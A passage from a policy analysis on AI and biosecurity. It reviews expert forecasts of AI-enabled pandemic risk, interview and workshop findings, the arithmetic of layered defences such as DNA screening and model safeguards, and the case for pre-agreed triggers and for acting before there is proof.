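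The institute recruited its experts from leading molecular biology laboratories, a consortium of engineering biologists, think tanks, and major workshops on AI and biosecurity. About 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had doctorates. People who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity usually already think the subject matters, which could raise the estimates. But the superforecasters, whom the institute invited for their record in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, gave similar answers about AI's abilities, so recruiting worried specialists probably doesn't explain the whole result.

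| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with AI safeguards and mandatory DNA screening | 0.4% |

The predicted fall in risk with safeguards is from 1.25% to 0.4%, not from 1.5%, because the 0.4% figure is for the influenza scenario. Safeguards would remove about 90% of the risk AI adds in that scenario and about two-thirds of the scenario's total risk.

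The safeguards in the question were also stricter than anything now in force. Companies would keep the weights of their leading models closed and make the models hard to jailbreak, or trick into answering forbidden questions. Major economies would require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. No government could adopt all of these safeguards today, because developers have already released capable open-weight models.

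Most respondents didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. The institute's next survey gives a reason to doubt that the risk is now 1.5% a year, as the first panel's conditional forecasts would imply. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters gave a median of 0.3% when o3 had already passed the test. This was a different group answering a slightly broader question, which also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. Still, if the first panel's conditional forecasts had been a good guide, the second group's estimate should have been several times higher. Perhaps the first panel treated a pass by early 2026 as a sign that AI would be advancing rapidly in everything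 else too.

The second survey also asked people to predict the result of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, but only 5% did. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median forecast of 40%, and superforecasters were the most accurate, with 16%. So experts underestimated how well AI would do on a written test but overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory. After respondents learned the result, the median estimate of the yearly risk fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 of the 65 who answered again didn't change their estimates.

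The experts also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. In the second survey, the middle half of the first-round estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. A government can reasonably conclude from these studies that informed people think the risk is small in any one year, that AI could multiply it, and that screening and model safeguards together would remove much of the increase. It shouldn't rely on the exact numbers, because nobody has tested the two measures together.

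### What interviews and workshops add

*Generative AI for Biosciences* (Zhang, Chakraborty and colleagues, October 2025) reports interviews with 130 people: 43 from industry, 41 from universities, 29 from government and 17 from policy organisations. About 76% were concerned about the misuse of AI in biology, and 74% wanted new or clearer governance. Concern was highest among people from policy organisations (94%) and universities (83%). Subtracting these two groups from the total gives a figure of about two-thirds for industry and government combined.

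The team lists the interviewees' sectors and some of their institutions, but doesn't say how it chose the individuals. Many worked for DNA suppliers, screening companies or security agencies, which gave them professional reasons to take the threat seriously. The interviewers also asked about emerging risks and gaps in governance, and people will usually identify gaps if they discuss them for 45 minutes. The 74% is weak support for any particular law, because it would include both people who want clearer guidance for DNA suppliers and people who want to license AI models.

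One of the published figures on existing screening tools can't be right as it stands. The team reports that 47% of interviewees, or about 61 people, doubted the tools, but also that 91.8% of those concerned about misuse, or about 91 people, considered them inadequate. Neither figure is reliable enough to quote until the team explains the difference.

RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* summarises a workshop that RAND Europe and NTI held alongside the 2025 AI summit in Paris. The participants, about 25 experts from government, industry and research, strongly supported "if-then" rules, which tie a measurable warning sign to a response agreed beforehand. But workshops are better at bringing out reasons than at measuring opinion. The hosts also convened the group and both work on this kind of policy, so the enthusiasm might not extend to virologists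 at large.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (January 2026) describes a June 2025 meeting in Washington. More than 50 invited experts attended, along with congressional staff. They favoured layered defences: safeguards on models, DNA screening, monitoring, and preparation for attacks that get through. They thought the most practical steps for now were outside the models, such as in the DNA supply chain. The federation added its own policy options, which the participants didn't endorse.

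The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that supported the IST survey, also funded and helped run that meeting, and one of its staff wrote a briefing paper for the participants. The published findings nevertheless describe many of the most serious risks as speculative and warn against assuming that impressive output from a model means real capability.

80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* is the best source for the sharpest disagreements. 80,000 Hours chose experts it considered trustworthy and established, all at least mid-career, and promised not to name them, which made it easier for them to be blunt. One expert called ChatGPT "completely uninteresting" as a threat, while another thought AI might be extremely good at creating biological weapons within a year. The interviews took place about a year before publication, so they reflect the range of opinion in the early days of chatbots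 better than the range today.

About five of the twelve experts wanted tighter control over biological materials or over the step from a digital design to a physical product. One of them was the expert who dismissed chatbots. That expert thought everyone would eventually have powerful open design tools, leaving DNA orders as the only place to control access. When people recommend the same measure for opposite reasons, a government can adopt it without first deciding who is right about AI.

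*Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026), a journal article from RAND, sorts measures by how practical they are and how much they would achieve. Its favoured list includes:

- filters on what people ask of biological design tools and what the tools produce
- rewards for people who find safety flaws
- better outbreak surveillance and attribution
- checks on a design tool's records before anyone makes the DNA
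- proper enforcement of existing rules on materials and equipment

Enforcing existing rules gets little attention in the AI debate, but it needs no new law and no agreement about what chatbots can do.

Calls for layered defence are not all independent. Steph Guerra, who argued for it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, also led a RAND report on the subject, according to *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026). Guerra also co-authored *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026), the proceedings of a workshop that RAND held with Helena.

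### How much protection three layers give

The argument for layering measures is partly arithmetic. Suppose 1,000 people attempt a biological attack and a government has three mediocre measures, each of which stops 70% of the attempts that reach it. The first lets 300 through, the second 90, and the third 27, so together they stop 97.3%.

The calculation assumes that the measures fail independently, so that getting past one makes an attacker no more likely to get past the next, but real measures often fail together. For example, an AI company's trusted access scheme, a DNA supplier's customer check and a cloud laboratory's vetting all rely on the customer belonging to a respectable institution, so an attacker with a real job at a good university may pass all three.

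In each row of this table, every measure still stops exactly 70% of attempts when tested alone.

| How the failures are related | Attempts that get through, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| All three measures fail independently | 27 |
| Two always fail together, and the third is independent | 90 |
| 100 attackers have credentials that defeat all three | 110 |
| 200 attackers have credentials that defeat all three | 202 |
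| All three always fail together | 300 |

In the case with 100 credentialed attackers, each measure misses 300 attempts, including those 100, so it misses 200 of the other 900, or about 22%. The chance that all three measures miss any given one of those 900 is about 1%, so about 10 get through. With the 100 credentialed attackers, the total is about 110, four times the original figure. Testing each measure by itself would never reveal this problem, so a government should also hire people to attempt the whole sequence, from opening an AI account to receiving a DNA delivery, using harmless material.

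The same example shows how to choose the next measure. Adding a fourth measure that stops 70% but also lets through anyone with credentials would reduce the number from 110 only to about 102. One that stops 70% of people whether or not they have credentials would reduce it to 33. Intelligence work might do this, and so might workplace oversight of staff. A fairly poor measure can therefore add more protection than a good one if its weaknesses differ from those of the measures already in place.

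The Forecasting Research Institute's experts evidently didn't expect perfect independence either. They thought a package of closed weights, protection against jailbreaks and DNA screening would cut the total risk by about two-thirds, far less than 97%. Part of the remaining risk had nothing to do with AI.

### Why states change the sum

The three measures might stop none of the attempts by states, which can get around each of them. If 50 of the 1,000 attempts come from states and the measures stop 97.3% of the other 950, about 26 of those get through, along with all 50 from states. States would then make 5% of the attempts but account for about two-thirds of those that get through, and their attempts would probably be more dangerous.

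Adding a fourth independent measure that stops 70% of non-state attempts would reduce the total from 76 to 58. Persuading states to abandon half of their attempts instead would reduce it to 51. These numbers are invented, and real state programmes are too few for a percentage to describe them well. But once the obvious checks on individuals are in place, more checks of the same kind do little about state programmes, the largest remaining danger.

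The RAND report that Guerra led, summarised in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion by sorting attackers into six types, from a poorly resourced individual to a state whose science is close to America's. Governments can often block a lone attacker by cutting off information and materials. Ideologically driven groups are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter, while states are hard to block and easier to deter. The report proposes nine defences so that when one fails against a type of attacker, others can back it up.

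Some of the nine measures combine information as well as adding obstacles. An AI company may see one odd conversation and a DNA supplier one odd order. Neither would act on that evidence alone, but the two together could justify an investigation. Pooling warnings like this needs strict limits, for the same reasons that AI companies need them when they share bans with each other.

RAND's scheme considers only disasters about ten times as bad as COVID-19 or worse, and concentrates on preventing a release. A government that also worries about smaller attacks, accidents and natural outbreaks should give more weight to surveillance, masks and vaccines than the scheme does. Several of the defences are less effective if the United States acts alone, and the hardest would take more than four years to build.

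### Agreeing on triggers in advance

In 2023, while Raj Panjabi was the White House's top biosecurity official, the Situation Room told him that H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a remote Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president immediately. If the virus was spreading between people, the government would have to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days. Panjabi's team had already agreed that sustained spread between people would be the trigger for action. They compared data from nearby emergency rooms with data from earlier years, found nothing unusual, and advised waiting.

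Panjabi wants governments to handle AI the same way, by choosing specific events to watch for and deciding beforehand how to respond to each. He proposes three such events. The last two columns of the table contain an assessment of whether they would work as triggers.

| Trigger | Paired action | Who could observe it | Would it come in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone without advanced biological expertise uses AI to overcome experimental problems that used to need expert judgement | Independent evaluators test models before release | Researchers running trials, or a company investigating its users | Only if the tests happen before release |
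| Someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern, or sends one to an automated laboratory | Watermarks and tracing tools for biological design systems | The supplier or laboratory, if it can tell that AI made the sequence | Yes for that order, if the check comes before shipping |
| Proof emerges that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work | Wider screening at DNA suppliers, cloud laboratories and benchtop synthesisers | Researchers running laboratory trials | Probably a year or more late |

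A government has to take the actions paired with the first two triggers before it can detect those triggers. Independent testing is the most reliable way to discover that AI has replaced expert judgement, and a supplier may be unable to recognise an AI-generated sequence without a watermark or a record from the design tool. Panjabi seems to intend this, since he describes the actions as necessary for watching for each event. On this reading, the triggers are reasons to act now and provide no guidance on how to respond once the events occur.

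The trigger based on hands-on experience is closer to the bird flu example but much slower. The Senate's DNA screening bill allows a year for writing rules. Even if Hong and colleagues' trial had found a large effect and Congress had passed the bill the week the results came out, that year would have ended about 18 months after the experiment, when people were using much more capable models. In the Cambodian case, hospitals were already collecting the data, and officials knew who could approve the money.

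"Substantially reduced" also needs a number, or officials will argue about whether it has happened. In Parry and colleagues' survey, respondents' median estimate of the yearly risk rose to 0.7% when they imagined a repeat of the trial in which 25% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, against 5% with the internet alone. In a trial the size of the original, that would be about 19 people against 4, a difference too large to attribute to chance. A government could adopt 25% as its trigger, as long as somebody repeats the trial for each generation of models. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense wants repeatable trials, test facilities and experts in place before a crisis. The trial should include trained biologists as well as novices.

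Triggers suit measures that take effect quickly but are too burdensome to keep in force all the time. An AI company that hosts its model can limit professional biology help to vetted users within a day, and a developer can postpone an open-weight release. Screening laws and factories take years, so a government that waits for a trigger before starting on them will be too late. Each trigger also needs a named official with the power to act on it. Panjabi complains that AI crossed an important threshold this year and no action followed, because nobody had decided in advance what to do.

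### Whether to act before there is proof

Guerra wants the layers in place before anyone demonstrates that AI-enabled biological weapons work. Almost all modern bioterrorist attacks have done limited harm because they used substances such as anthrax or ricin, which don't spread from person to person, whereas a designed virus might. Guerra accepts that AI can't yet design viruses that infect people, and that making the bacterial viruses required elite scientists in well-equipped laboratories. Guerra therefore wants governments to hurry and build defences while they still have time, because waiting for an attack would leave them late.

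Guerra also concedes that each layer has gaps, and relies on early warning, attribution and fast response to deal with attackers who get past the controls. Guerra thinks a fast response would deter attackers only if governments publicly showed that it worked by containing natural outbreaks wherever they occur. Guerra wants cooperation with China because controls covering half the world won't be enough.

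Opponents of acting early give different reasons. Arnold and Mauroni (2026) argue in *Possible Is Not Plausible* that discussion of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has become "fantastical", and that nightmare scenarios now drive policy. According to Kaelber, those who dismiss the threat include Claus Wilke and David Bellamy, two scientists with experience of both AI and synthetic virus design. Kaelber disagrees with them, but expects AI biology tools to produce cures before they cause harm, so slowing the tools down would mean that some patients die who could have been cured.

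Another objection is about the quality of the evidence. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (December 2024) argues for experiments with proper controls and realistic conditions, and against making companies carry out assessments that lack a sound basis. A bad test can hold back a safe model or certify a dangerous one. The paper predates the planning studies in which AI clearly helped trained biologists, but its call for better experiments still holds. At the Federation of American Scientists' meeting, one participant pointed out that research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and tested models from 2022.

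There is good reason not to treat every biologist as a suspect. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that American universities produce nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University says that having the skills "doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon".

Twenty-five years without such an attack is weaker evidence about the overall risk than it seems. For PhD biologists without AI, Righetti's figures imply only 0.15 expected attempts over that period. If the true rate were ten times higher, the expected number would be 1.5, and there would still be a 22% chance of seeing none. The record is therefore consistent with both Righetti's estimate and a much worse one. Waiting another few years would add very little information unless an attack occurred.

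Better laboratory trials could settle more questions, and they are cheap compared with almost everything else on the list. Waiting for evidence makes sense for a broad research ban or a licensing system, which would disrupt honest work from the first day and which a government could tighten later. There is little reason to delay defences that would take four years to build and would also help in a natural pandemic. Participants at the Washington meeting called some of these "no-regret" measures. DNA screening falls in between, since it costs something now, though fairly little, and takes a long time to set up.

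Acting early can also focus attention on the wrong risks. One of 80,000 Hours' experts warned that a rushed field might settle on one way of thinking and overlook other dangers. Laws that use computing power to decide which AI models to cover may be an example, because they miss small biological models. Early rules should therefore have review dates, and the people who write them should say what evidence would change their minds. If repeated trials found that current models gave both trained biologists and novices little help in the laboratory, AI companies should unblock more professional biology and governments should let them.
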